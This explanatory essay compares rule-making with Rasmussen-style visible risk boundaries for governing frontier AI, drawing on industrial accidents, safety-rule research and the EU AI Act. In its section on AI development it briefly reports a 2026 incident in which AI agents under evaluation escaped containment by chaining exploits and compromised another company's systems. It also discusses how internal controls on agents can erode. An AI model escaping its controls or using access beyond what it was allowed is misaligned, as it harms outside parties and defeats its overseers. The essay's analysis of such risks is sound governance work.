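# Adding Rules or Making Risk Boundaries Visible: Two Strategies for Governing Frontier AI

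## What the two strategies are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Legislators, regulators and many of these companies want to prevent the models from causing severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. One strategy is to add rules that require developers to take certain steps before and after releasing a model. Another is to find out where safe operation ends and make that boundary visible to the people whose daily decisions move a model toward it.

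A developer about to release a model may have met every rule, with a signed risk assessment, test results on file and a published summary, while nobody in the company knows how close the model is to causing unacceptable harm or how much weaker its safeguards could get before it did. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that organisations can complete every safety process and still slide toward failure. They draw on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the slide works but not how often it ends in disaster. The gap in the developer's knowledge extends beyond one careless company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),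 developers' safety policies typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

### Rasmussen's diagram of drift

The idea of a visible boundary comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who worked for decades at Risø National Laboratory. His group began by designing control systems for hazardous process plants. Accident records then led the group to study the operators and their displays, then the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually managers and lawmakers. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) put much of what they had learned into one diagram.

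A task fixes what people must deliver, but it leaves them some freedom in how they work, such as how often they check their work or which steps they skip on a busy day. Rasmussen drew all the possible ways of working as an open space, with an organisation's current practice as a point in it. The space has three limits. Past the first, the organisation fails economically. Past the second, the workload is more than people will accept. Past the third, operation is no longer acceptably safe. This third limit is the risk boundary, and its position doesn't depend on whether anyone has located it.

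Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure. Workers soon learn which way of doing a job takes the least effort, and adopt it to avoid overload. Both pressures move working practice toward the risk boundary, because nothing in ordinary work counteracts them.

The point moves irregularly because conditions differ from day to day and people improvise and experiment. Rasmussen compared this local variation to Brownian motion, the random jitter of molecules in a gas. The variation alone would have no consistent direction, but under steady pressure people tend to keep the changes that save money or effort, so normal practice gradually moves toward the boundary. This movement, called drift, can happen without anyone intending it or doing anything that colleagues would find strange. If practice crosses the boundary and the crossing can't be reversed, an accident may follow.

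People usually cannot see the boundary, so they steer by a perceived boundary, the place where they believe it lies. In Rasmussen's drawing, campaigns for a "safety culture" push back against the other pressures, and the perceived boundary settles some way inside the real one. He labelled the gap between the two the "error margin", but his text also uses "margin" for the whole distance from normal operation to the point where people lose control. The wider sense is more useful because drift reduces that whole distance.

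People misjudge risk partly because hazardous systems have several independent defences, so skipping one has no visible effect. How far one person can safely go also depends on what others have already done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments had made decisions about the ship's design, berths, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns, each trying to be cost-effective in their own area. None of them could see how these decisions combined to leave the ship in a state where a single act could cause the accident.

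Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the diagram to overfull hospitals. They wrote that only an accident gives unambiguous information about where the boundary is. Organisations therefore set their own working limit, which they call the marginal boundary, and try to stay inside it. A painful, publicised accident usually moves this limit inward in one step. During long periods without accidents, it gradually moves outward as staff go past it without consequence and the new position becomes normal. Barkett and colleagues describe this happening at NASA, where engineers had documented erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals for years before Challenger, and each flight that came back made the next one easier to approve.

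Cook and Rasmussen also argued that an organisation can work close to its limit for a long time if its practice shifts only in small increments, while one that makes sudden large shifts can go from low risk to high risk at once. A frontier developer may be the second kind, because a new model can differ so much from its predecessor that the company crosses the boundary in a single release, with no gradual drift for anyone to notice.

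Rasmussen's influential diagram has no scales. To support it, he cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, in which he found a systematic migration under cost pressure, while others had seen a coincidence of independent errors. All four cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organisations under the same pressure stopped in time. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen still knew of few studies that had tracked an organisation's position in the diagram's space over time.

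For a frontier developer, economic failure means running out of money or losing customers to a rival, and overload means a test team has more to check than it has time for. Barkett and colleagues describe the resulting pressure. An evaluation that might delay a release threatens the company's competitive position, and so does a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave) whose findings might block a product. Under this pressure, a company that shortens a test and sees no harm can easily do it again.

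### The chain of control

Another diagram in Rasmussen's 1997 paper shows who controls a hazardous process, and through whom. Frontier AI fits onto it without much forcing.

| Level | What it hands down | What it learns from below | Counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses | A legislature that passes an AI law |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports | The agency that enforces the law; industry bodies |
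| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews | The developer's board and executives |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports | Managers who set release dates and testing time |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data | Engineers who train and test the model |
| Hazardous process | | | The model, in training and in use |

People at every level have to interpret the requirements they receive from above, and each level adds its own choices. A law that requires a risk assessment becomes a paragraph of company policy, then two weeks in a release plan, then an engineer's decision about which tests to run. Information also has to travel back up because, as Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." If the engineers record only that they have finished the tests, the regulator can learn nothing more, and the margin remains unknown at every level.

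Each level also faces its own pressures, from politics at the top, markets in the middle, and new technology at the bottom, and each changes at its own speed. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than management structures, and that legislation was changing even more slowly.

AI researchers have begun to use this picture. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) uses it to test the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. One question is whether the sources of risk, the evidence and the authority to correct problems are all within reach of whoever is governing. That is doubtful for frontier AI. The staff of a chemical plant run the hazardous process themselves, whereas customers account for much of a released model's use. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, the model also runs on machines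 the developer never sees.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules can enter this chain at any level, and they differ in how much they settle in advance. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, compares workplace safety rules with national regulations and sorts both by how much discretion they leave. The categories also apply to AI, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes an example of each.

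An action rule specifies exactly what people must or must not do, such as requiring everyone on a building site to wear an approved hard hat. California's Senate Bill 53 contains one for AI. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies on their websites, and an inspector can check in a minute whether they have.

With a process rule, the authority prescribes a procedure, such as a risk assessment before any new task, but not the result. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, but they decide where the tiers lie.

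A goal rule sets the result and leaves the means open. Under the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This is a rule even though OpenAI wrote it for itself, because Hale and colleagues count any routine that anybody devises as a rule, including one devised by the person who follows it. Regulations are the rules that an outside authority imposes and backs with sanctions.

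Both kinds of rule have drawbacks. Inspectors can verify compliance with an action rule before any harm occurs, but covering a field takes many action rules, and each will have cases it doesn't fit. Goal rules have fewer exceptions, but they leave companies and inspectors less certain about what counts as compliance.

A call to "add rules" is therefore incomplete until the caller specifies the kind of rule. Suppose legislators learn that a model has helped criminals break into hospital networks. They could write an action rule that forbids developers to offer certain functions to anonymous customers, a process rule that requires developers to assess the risk of misuse before each release, or a goal rule that caps how much help any released model may give attackers. When Rasmussen objected to control from above, he meant detailed prescriptions of conduct. He counted laws that set objectives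 as a form of the feedback control he favoured.

Much of the AI regulation in dispute consists of compliance duties, which are legal duties to document, assess, certify or report. Most of these are process rules. One example is conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. Another is a duty to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

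Critics of these duties fear box-ticking, where people meet the form of a duty without the thought or action that its drafters wanted. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to AI, describing model-focused auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that people perform without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. "Unvalidated" means that the benefit is unproven, which is a weaker charge than saying that there is none.

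### Where the strategies overlap

Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, set out the visible-boundary strategy in three steps: identify the boundaries of safe performance, make them visible to decision-makers, and counteract the pressures that drive decision-makers toward them. This strategy can include rules, and a goal rule can carry out part of it. Hale and colleagues give the example of a factory that may release no more than 200 tons of mercury into the air each year. That rule states a boundary in units that a plant manager can measure. But a regulator set the limit, and it may be well below or above the level at which mercury does unacceptable harm.

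OpenAI's goal has no such units. Someone who wants to obey it must first decide what "sufficiently minimized" means and then work out how to get there. Hale and colleagues expect both steps to be necessary wherever nobody can measure the outcome concretely. A goal rule whose outcome can't be measured leaves the boundary about as hard to see as it was before.

Developers try to be more specific in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which risks they test for, what level of risk leads them to act, and how they respond. METR counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025, and California's law requires large frontier developers to write one and comply with it.

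Many safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats.

The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without further safeguards. Once a model has crossed it, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the model, with safeguards added, is safe enough to release or train further. Only the second threshold concerns the risk boundary itself. A capability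 threshold is closer to Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary, a limit that an organisation sets for itself ahead of the danger and can redraw.

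## The case for making the boundary visible

Rasmussen began his case for visible boundaries by arguing that no one who writes an action rule can foresee all the local conditions of the job. Rule writers also tend to consider one task in isolation, while the person at work has several going at once, each restricting how the others can be done. People never follow rules, laws or instructions to the letter, he wrote, and civil servants can hold a strike simply by working exactly to rule. Even nuclear plant operators, who have some of the tightest instructions in industry, modify them, and Rasmussen thought their violations quite rational given the workload and the time available.

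Written instructions are therefore a poor standard for judging what went wrong in an accident. Investigators can easily find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice, so Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews often named human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases.

Such reviews don't compare accidents with days when nothing went wrong. Sidney Dekker's *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003) cites research suggesting that departures from procedure are about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If so, finding that someone broke a rule before an accident does little to explain why it happened.

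### Dekker's double bind

Dekker, also a safety researcher, described a passenger jet that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The crew noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told the co-pilot not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker doesn't claim that the co-pilot's plan would have saved them. The pilots didn't know how badly the aircraft was damaged, or whether they could land without dumping fuel.

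He describes their position as a double bind. When the result is bad, others blame them for inflexibility if they stuck to a procedure that no longer fit, or for departing from it if they did so without knowing enough. Threats and closer supervision don't remove the bind. They make staff wait for more evidence before adapting, and in an emergency there may be no time to wait. Organisations still often respond this way. After American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, a headquarters in Europe sent out a set of rules several inches thick to guarantee that it would never happen again.

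Dekker accepts the use of procedures. He grants that people often credit standard procedures with making commercial aviation safe, and he warns that giving people leeway without the skill to use it produces more failed improvisations. He advises watching the gap between procedure and practice, finding out why it exists, and training people to judge when to adapt, though he admits that how to train this judgment remains unclear.

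Managers can badly misread that gap. In aircraft maintenance, a supervisor takes a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite a missing tool or a half-hour turnaround. A signed evaluation report at a frontier developer could carry the same two meanings.

### What layered defences hide

Departures from procedure are more worrying because cost pressure pushes them in a particular direction. Rasmussen didn't think managers could suppress these departures, or that they should try. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, a paper from the late 1980s, he argued that organisations become reliable by learning and adapting, which requires changing their procedures. But they lacked a way to see how far they could safely go. Dekker points out that managers can easily measure punctuality and use of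 capacity, but it is much harder to measure how much safety they gave up to improve them.

Large hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, in which an accident can happen only if several independent defences all fail at once. Designers can then show a very low accident rate using parts that each fail often enough for their failure rates to have been measured. Rasmussen accepted this arithmetic but still wrote of a "fallacy", because the design also removes feedback. A driver in Paris at rush hour survives because every slip has an immediate, visible effect that the driver can correct. A technician who leaves a standby pump disconnected sees no effect, and the error remains until someone looks for it or an emergency exposes it.

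An invented example shows how much this can matter. A plant has three independent defences against a hazard, and each fails 1 time in 100 when the plant needs it. The hazard gets through only if all three fail together:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 demands

Under cost pressure, two of the defences decay until they fail half the time:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/100 = 1 in 400 demands

The plant is now 2,500 times more dangerous. Yet if the hazard arises once a year, 99.75% of years still pass without an accident, and the safety file still lists three defences.

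The decayed plant has about a 97.5% chance of going ten years without an accident, and a sound plant is almost certain to, so an accident-free decade barely helps managers tell which one they have. Testing the defences directly would help far more. A defence that fails half the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests in a row, while a sound one has about a 90% chance.

Rasmussen expected more safety from shortening the time that such hidden faults last than from making them rarer. Suppose one of the invented plant's defences works for 99 weeks on average before it breaks, and staff repair it within a week. It is out of action 1% of the time. If nobody notices the fault for 99 weeks, it is out of action half the time, even though it breaks no more easily. Doubling how long the defence works before breaking would only reduce this to a third, while finding and repairing each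 fault within a week would bring it back to 1%.

Companies had the information they needed to look for these faults, but they rarely used it. Rasmussen complained that they typically carried out a risk analysis once, to get a new plant accepted. The resulting risk figure was valid only if the plant was operated and maintained as the analysis assumed. He wanted staff to monitor whether those assumptions held throughout the plant's life, but the analysts hadn't written the documents for that purpose, and no manager can read a safety report before every decision. He also thought that separate risk management programmes were an early target for cost cuts because their successes aren't visible.

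This is an argument against filing a document and forgetting it, a common form of box-ticking, but not against every compliance duty. A process rule requiring the hypothetical plant to test each defence monthly and report failures would have revealed the decay.

### Decisions that combine out of sight

Decay is harder to notice when different people look after different defences. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193.

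Rasmussen's diagram of the causes has two main branches, stability and docking. In the stability branch, a shipyard had added the weight of extra equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers let too many people on board. The docking branch includes the different berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the ship's transfer to the Zeebrugge route, time pressure from operations managers, the crew's working patterns, and rules of thumb that had become unsafe.

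Anyone can trace these connections after the accident, but beforehand a passenger manager could not have worked out a safe number of passengers without knowing how much extra weight the trucks carried. An action rule for each department would have had the same weakness unless whoever wrote it knew about all the other departments.

Rasmussen went further and claimed that if an extra safety measure had prevented the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. That claim is hard to test because nobody can rerun the voyage, and it understates what a good action rule can do. Requiring someone to confirm that the doors are shut before a ferry leaves port removes one cause of disaster, even if the ship remains overloaded.

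Rasmussen treated risk management as a control problem. Detailed rules from above are like a heating timer that follows its schedule whatever the temperature, since they work only for disturbances that the rule-makers predicted. Rasmussen wanted something closer to a thermostat, which measures the room's temperature and responds to it. Just as a thermostat needs accurate readings, each decision maker needs to know the current state of the system and where its limits lie, in terms that relate to the choices that person makes. Smooth production does not provide this information. When an American nuclear industry body argued that a plant's high availability was an indirect sign of safety, Rasmussen replied that availability was necessary for safety but not sufficient.

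### Three ways to keep people away from the boundary

In his 1997 paper, Rasmussen compared three remedies: a wider margin, safety campaigns and visible boundaries.

An organisation can widen the margin by redesigning equipment or procedures so that normal operation is further from the point where people lose control. Rasmussen expected people to adapt and use up most of the gain. Safety then depends on how well they can recover from a mistake near the boundary. If the redesign makes the loss of control more sudden or leaves less room for recovery, it can make the system more dangerous.

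Safety campaigns can keep practice away from the boundary, but only while they continue, because the pressure to cut costs never stops. Rasmussen credited such efforts with the high level of safety that industry had already reached, but he doubted that more of them would improve it much further.

He considered making boundaries visible the most promising approach, provided people also get a chance to learn to cope near them. His earlier paper had proposed computer systems that would warn decision makers when a condition for safe operation no longer held and show an index of the current level of safety. In the invented plant, a manager about to cut the maintenance budget would see the measured failure rate of each defence, and an overall risk of 1 in 400 beside the accepted 1 in a million.

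Rasmussen preferred making the boundary visible because it allows for people's habit of adapting. Staff will keep looking for cheaper and easier ways to work, whatever their instructions say. If they can see the boundary, they can make those changes and still stop before crossing it, rather than relying on where they believe it is.

Rasmussen added that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin, because large margins tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. In the invented plant, managers who regularly measured their defences and knowingly ran at a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be accepting 100 times the risk on file. They would still be 25 times safer than managers who trusted the file but were really running at 1 in 400. Rasmussen also expected a saving, since a company that can see its limits doesn't need to run "blind" on over-cautious safety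 factors.

This claim depends on the measurement being good and on people acting on it. A large margin is still safer than a small one when both are checked, so Rasmussen shows only that checking is valuable. He based his ranking of the remedies on reasoning about how people adapt, without a trial that compared all three. He also left open whether anyone could identify the boundaries in less structured kinds of work, and he and Svedung were still asking that three years later.

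Rasmussen conceded that control through detailed rules from above may be effective in a stable society, where planners can base instructions and tools on a careful analysis of each task. But he argued that industry now changed too quickly for this approach. He cited an estimate that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate rules. A frontier AI developer replaces its models many times in that period.

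Rasmussen also noticed that laws with broad objectives left so much to companies that people feared regulators couldn't enforce them. Governments had therefore typically required companies to document how they were carrying out the law, and to disclose the documents to regulators and to the people at risk. So the strategy he favoured also imposes compliance duties, and its success depends partly on whether those documents accurately describe the state of the defences.

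### Which premises hold for AI development

Rasmussen's doubt about instructions applies to most of the work of building a frontier model. In mature industries, norms build up over decades, often after accidents. Barkett and colleagues point out that an emerging technology has no such norms, so whatever companies currently do becomes the baseline. Anyone writing an action rule for testing next year's model has to guess what that model will be able to do.

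The doubt is weaker where software enforces the rule. A program that blocks every command outside an approved list works the same however busy the engineers are. But somebody has to write the list and approve changes to it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to analyse how a generic frontier developer controls the AI agents it uses internally. The documents describe controls such as approved command lists and restricted environments, but not who sets the policy each control enforces. The code reviews they describe assess each change separately, not the combined effect, so a developer could loosen its safeguards through many small changes that each looked reasonable. The researchers caution that companies may have people and procedures for this that they haven't disclosed.

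AI companies clearly face competitive pressure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and leaders of rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game theory paper on whether self-interested companies could slow down without government intervention, models two firms that each choose a speed, from a complete pause to a full race. Under some conditions, if the firms start out equal on safety, the only equilibrium is for both to race forever. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how companies could keep racing even when a safer pace is open to them.

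This kind of pressure is better evidence for Rasmussen's account of drift than for his remedy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that competition can make a risk worth taking even for people who don't underestimate it, and those people would learn nothing new from a visible boundary.

Layered defences can also decay unnoticed in AI development. Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variation in how people work could gradually make a developer's safeguards less independent of one another and less suited to the model they are meant to control. The safeguards were probably not independent to begin with. The calculation for the invented plant assumes that failures happen at random, but attackers look for a combination of weaknesses that works, and AI agents can do the same. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a July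 2026 incident in which agents being evaluated escaped containment by chaining several exploits, then compromised another company's systems. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would badly underestimate that kind of risk.

Attackers also give AI developers feedback that power plant operators rarely get about their emergency systems. Many people try to get around the filters on a widely used model, so a developer that studies these attempts can quickly learn that a filter has weakened. The developer can more easily miss such weakening in a defence that rarely faces a real test, such as a procedure for halting a model that has escaped its operators' control.

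Barkett and colleagues argue that separate decision makers are also a problem inside AI companies. Safety teams, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information, so a researcher's concern may never influence the decision to release a model. They cite the public departures of safety researchers as evidence, but concede that these are also consistent with companies learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. Carlucci and colleagues identify a more specific gap. The public documents give someone the authority to expand a model's deployment temporarily before an audit, but give no named person or body the matching authority to cut it back.

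Anyone trying to control something needs a good way to measure it, but it is less clear that frontier developers have something suitable to measure. Engineers could inspect the space shuttle's O-rings and measure the erosion. Barkett and colleagues note that AI failures are more diffuse, and that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal for the system. If developers can't measure their distance from the boundary, Rasmussen's criticism of paper safety still applies, but they have no reading to display, as his remedy requires.

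His hope that people would learn to cope near the boundary also assumes that they can survive some mistakes there. Developers can practise on a contained model and learn from small failures, but they may not get that chance with the largest failures. Barkett and colleagues warn that these could be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for anyone to learn from.

Barkett and colleagues claim only that new rules, compliance requirements or accountability mechanisms are unlikely to be enough "on their own". Several of their recommendations are themselves rules. They want companies to respond to safety objections in writing, to require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and to give the power to halt a release to people who don't answer to the managers under pressure to ship.

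## The case for more and firmer rules

Rasmussen expected people who can see the boundary to stop before they cross it. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, was less willing to leave that decision to the person on the spot. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), he argued that risk management offers very little guidance to "end point decision-makers", and that they need rules.

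If an operator watching a tank fill has been told only to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, they have to decide within minutes how full is too full. A rule to close the inlet valve at 90% spares them that decision. Someone still has to choose the 90%, so Hopkins saw risk management and rules as complementary. He wanted companies to turn the results of their risk management into rules wherever they could. He thought investment and design decisions needed such rules too, though he acknowledged that this was more controversial.

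Operators face other difficulties besides lack of time. In an earlier book about the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, Hopkins argued that people who assess risks at their own plant face pressure over what they conclude, and that a centrally set rule is less exposed to bias and to the wish to justify a particular outcome. Peter Webb's *Prescription* (2009) reports this argument and disputes much of it.

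In remarks quoted in Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), Hopkins also said that BP's safety experts had answered to commercial managers who tended to put production first, and that BP reversed this after the Macondo oil well blowout of 2010. An evaluator at a frontier developer could likewise answer to commercial managers and have to judge, a week before a launch, whether an ambiguous test result is bad enough to delay it. If the company had already ruled that no model with such a result may ship, the evaluator would only have to report the result.

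### A distance rule at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation column. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent, formed a cloud and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in portable wooden trailers that the refinery used as offices. Six months earlier, staff had approved placing a contractors' trailer less than 150 feet from the unit.

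The refinery's rules called for a specialist analysis of the site if the trailer was less than 350 feet from any process unit. The engineer leading the review correctly recorded on a checklist that it was, but mistook a separate, routine building checklist for the analysis and filled that in instead. Nobody from the unit attended the meeting. The team worried about forklift trucks hitting pedestrians and did not discuss explosions.

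Hopkins concluded that applying the 350-foot rule would probably have prevented all the deaths. Webb, who worked for a plastics manufacturer, thinks the distance was too short. Of the 22 people in the contractors' trailer, 11 died, and he estimates that 5 or 6 would have died even at 350 feet. The specialist analysis would not have helped, because its method predicted no deaths at the trailer's actual location. The method was based on the assumption that trailers roll in a blast, which protects the people inside, but Texas City tied its trailers down against hurricanes, as a summer student had pointed out in 1995.

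Webb's strongest example is a technician with no training in siting trailers. The technician thought the unit was in poor repair and told managers that the trailers were in a dangerous place. One manager had the authority to move them, but he checked that the paperwork existed and replied that the matter was "out of his hands". Webb concludes that the technician's informal judgement was right and that following the procedure had produced the wrong answer.

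This evidence counts against the refinery's procedure more than against Hopkins's argument. The checklist called for an analysis of trailers within 350 feet rather than forbidding them, so it was a process rule with a numerical threshold. Under a flat ban, the engineer would have had no second form to confuse with the first, and by Webb's own estimate, the ban would have saved about half of those who died in that trailer.

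Webb also describes how BP challenged its refineries in 1999 to cut fixed costs by 25%. Texas City offered 28%, which Webb counts as unhelpful obedience to a rule. The manager of the Coryton refinery in Britain used his own judgement to protect the safety margin and refused, and his career suffered. His case, however, supports Hopkins, because a firm rule on maintenance spending would have given him a justification he could cite.

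### Certainty, enforcement and equal treatment

Firm rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can check compliance with an action rule by looking. Hale and colleagues point out that goal and process rules are harder to inspect because each company complies in its own way, so the inspector has to learn each company's safety system in depth. They also cite a warning that vague goals create loopholes and make prosecution difficult.

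Regulators who guard against rare disasters particularly need something they can check. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, notes in a presentation on high-hazard industries that these regulators have difficulty telling from numbers whether their rules are reducing the risk. A regulator of frontier AI could wait years for informative accident statistics, but it can quickly find out whether a developer ran a required test.

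A rule that binds every competitor also makes caution less of a disadvantage, which matters to firms in the kind of race that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* modelled. If a law makes every firm spend six weeks testing a model, no firm falls behind the others by doing so. This works only among companies that the law covers, and only if none of them can comply with a token effort. Hale and colleagues therefore expect that the more people care about a level playing field, the more pressure there will be for concrete rules.

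The same rules don't cost every company the same, however. Hale and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance costs small businesses 30 to 36% more per employee than large ones. They add that companies sometimes support burdensome rules because the rules will hurt their competitors. A frontier developer with a large legal department may welcome a requirement that a start-up cannot afford.

Firm rules are also harder to argue around after the event, though people try. A company standard that applied at Texas City prohibited new stacks that vented straight into the air, and required staff to replace existing ones when they made major modifications. In 1997 the refinery replaced the whole drum and vent that later released the liquid. Managers told investigators that the rule did not apply because this was a "replacement in kind", but the US Chemical Safety Board disagreed. A vaguer rule would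 have made the managers' case easier to argue.

Supporters of firm rules can also point out that major accidents often involve broken rules. *Labour inspection and its impact on enterprises' compliance with safety regulations* (2013) cites an analysis of Chernobyl in which five of the seven human actions that led directly to the disaster departed from written procedures. Like other accident reviews, this count does not show how often people broke the procedures on days without accidents. But it does suggest that the procedures prohibited most of the actions that destroyed the reactor, so many of their limits were in the right place.

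The remaining problem is getting people to respect those limits. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) lists the main reasons workers break rules. Some feel experienced enough to do without them, and some see a shortcut. Others expect to have to bend the rules to get the work done, or have to improvise because nobody planned the job properly. Stricter enforcement might deter the first two groups, but the others need better planning or a better rule.

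### Rules as fixed limits and as working knowledge

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing views. In the first, experts impose rules from above as fixed, comprehensive limits, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, the operators are the experts. They build rules from local experience, and much of their skill lies in adapting those rules to varied conditions. Rasmussen and Dekker are closer to the second view.

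In Part 2 of *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys propose a cycle of rule management that draws on both. As Hale and colleagues describe it, the cycle starts with the rules already in use. Supervisors watch how people apply them and find out why they break some rules or meet cases that the rules don't cover. Managers then enforce the good rules and redesign or scrap the bad ones. To redesign a rule, they go back to the hazard and ask which controls it needs and whether those controls need a written rule. The people who will follow the new rule help to write and test it. After approving it, managers train everyone to use and adapt it, and the cycle repeats.

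Detailed regulation from outside can break this cycle. A company can't scrap an official rule that doesn't fit, so it looks for an interpretation that the inspector will accept. Its managers begin by asking what the regulator covers rather than which of their own rules are working. Hale and colleagues expect this to result in token compliance, or box-ticking. Goal and process rules do less harm because the company still has to translate them into its own action rules, which it can revise.

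An organisation can follow its rules strictly and still adapt them, but doing so is expensive. Webb describes research by Mathilde Bourrier, who studied maintenance at four French and American nuclear plants, staying three to five months at each. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers followed maintenance procedures to the letter. They immediately referred any procedure they found inadequate to an engineer who could change it, and the plant had as many of these engineers as maintenance foremen. At Bugey in France, workers adjusted procedures informally, relying on a long apprenticeship to know the limits of safety. Bourrier found no statistically significant difference in performance between the plants, although four plants are too few to rule one out. Diablo Canyon's system was so expensive that the plant had begun a major reorganisation.

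Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024) collects essays on how organisations can combine rules with frontline judgement. Le Coze's opening chapter gives rules much of the credit for two centuries of progress. He argues that market forces are incompatible with safety unless strong requirements counteract them, and that countries which tightened and enforced their safety laws became safer. He bases this on a broad reading of history and gives no figures. In one of his examples, a train fire at Meudon, France, in 1842 killed 55 passengers, many of them trapped behind doors that staff had locked after departure. Railway staff stopped locking the doors only after the fire, and the rules for lifeboats changed only after the Titanic sank with half the number it needed.

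Le Coze also describes how rules multiplied when governments replaced detailed prescriptions with self-regulation. Companies had to write the detailed rules themselves, and certification, audits and supplier contracts added more, until workers were managing the mass of rules as a risk in its own right. *Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) cites studies of nuclear and railway organisations in which the sheer volume of rules made them less effective. The case for firmer rules therefore gives little support for adding more, and a regulator who wants people to respect a few important limits has good reason to remove minor ones.

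Gudela Grote's chapter in the Le Coze and Journé volume explains how to choose between kinds of rule. She recommends an action rule when people already know the right action. When the right action depends on information that emerges during the work, she recommends a process rule for gathering that information and deciding what to do. If the uncertainty is great and can't be reduced beforehand, people need a goal rule that sets priorities.

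By Grote's test, deciding whether a new kind of model is safe to release calls mainly for process and goal rules. But developers can decide in advance who may copy a model's weights and what staff should do first if a model escapes its controls. Hale and colleagues note that emergencies create strong pressure for action rules because people have little time to decide.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

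The European Union's AI Act is the most rule-heavy AI law, and most of its detailed requirements concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as lifts. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

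| Duty | What the provider must do | Kind of rule | Does it fix where unacceptable risk begins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Process | No; the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Technical documentation | Describe the system's design, testing and performance in a file before sale, and keep it current | Process | No |
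| Record-keeping | Build the system to log events automatically, and keep the logs | Action | No |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Goal | No; the oversight must be in proportion to the risk |
| Quality management | Maintain written procedures for design, testing, incident reporting and compliance | Process | No |
| Conformity assessment | Show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements | Process | No; it checks the other duties |
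| Registration | Enter the system in an official database, for most of the listed uses | Action | No |

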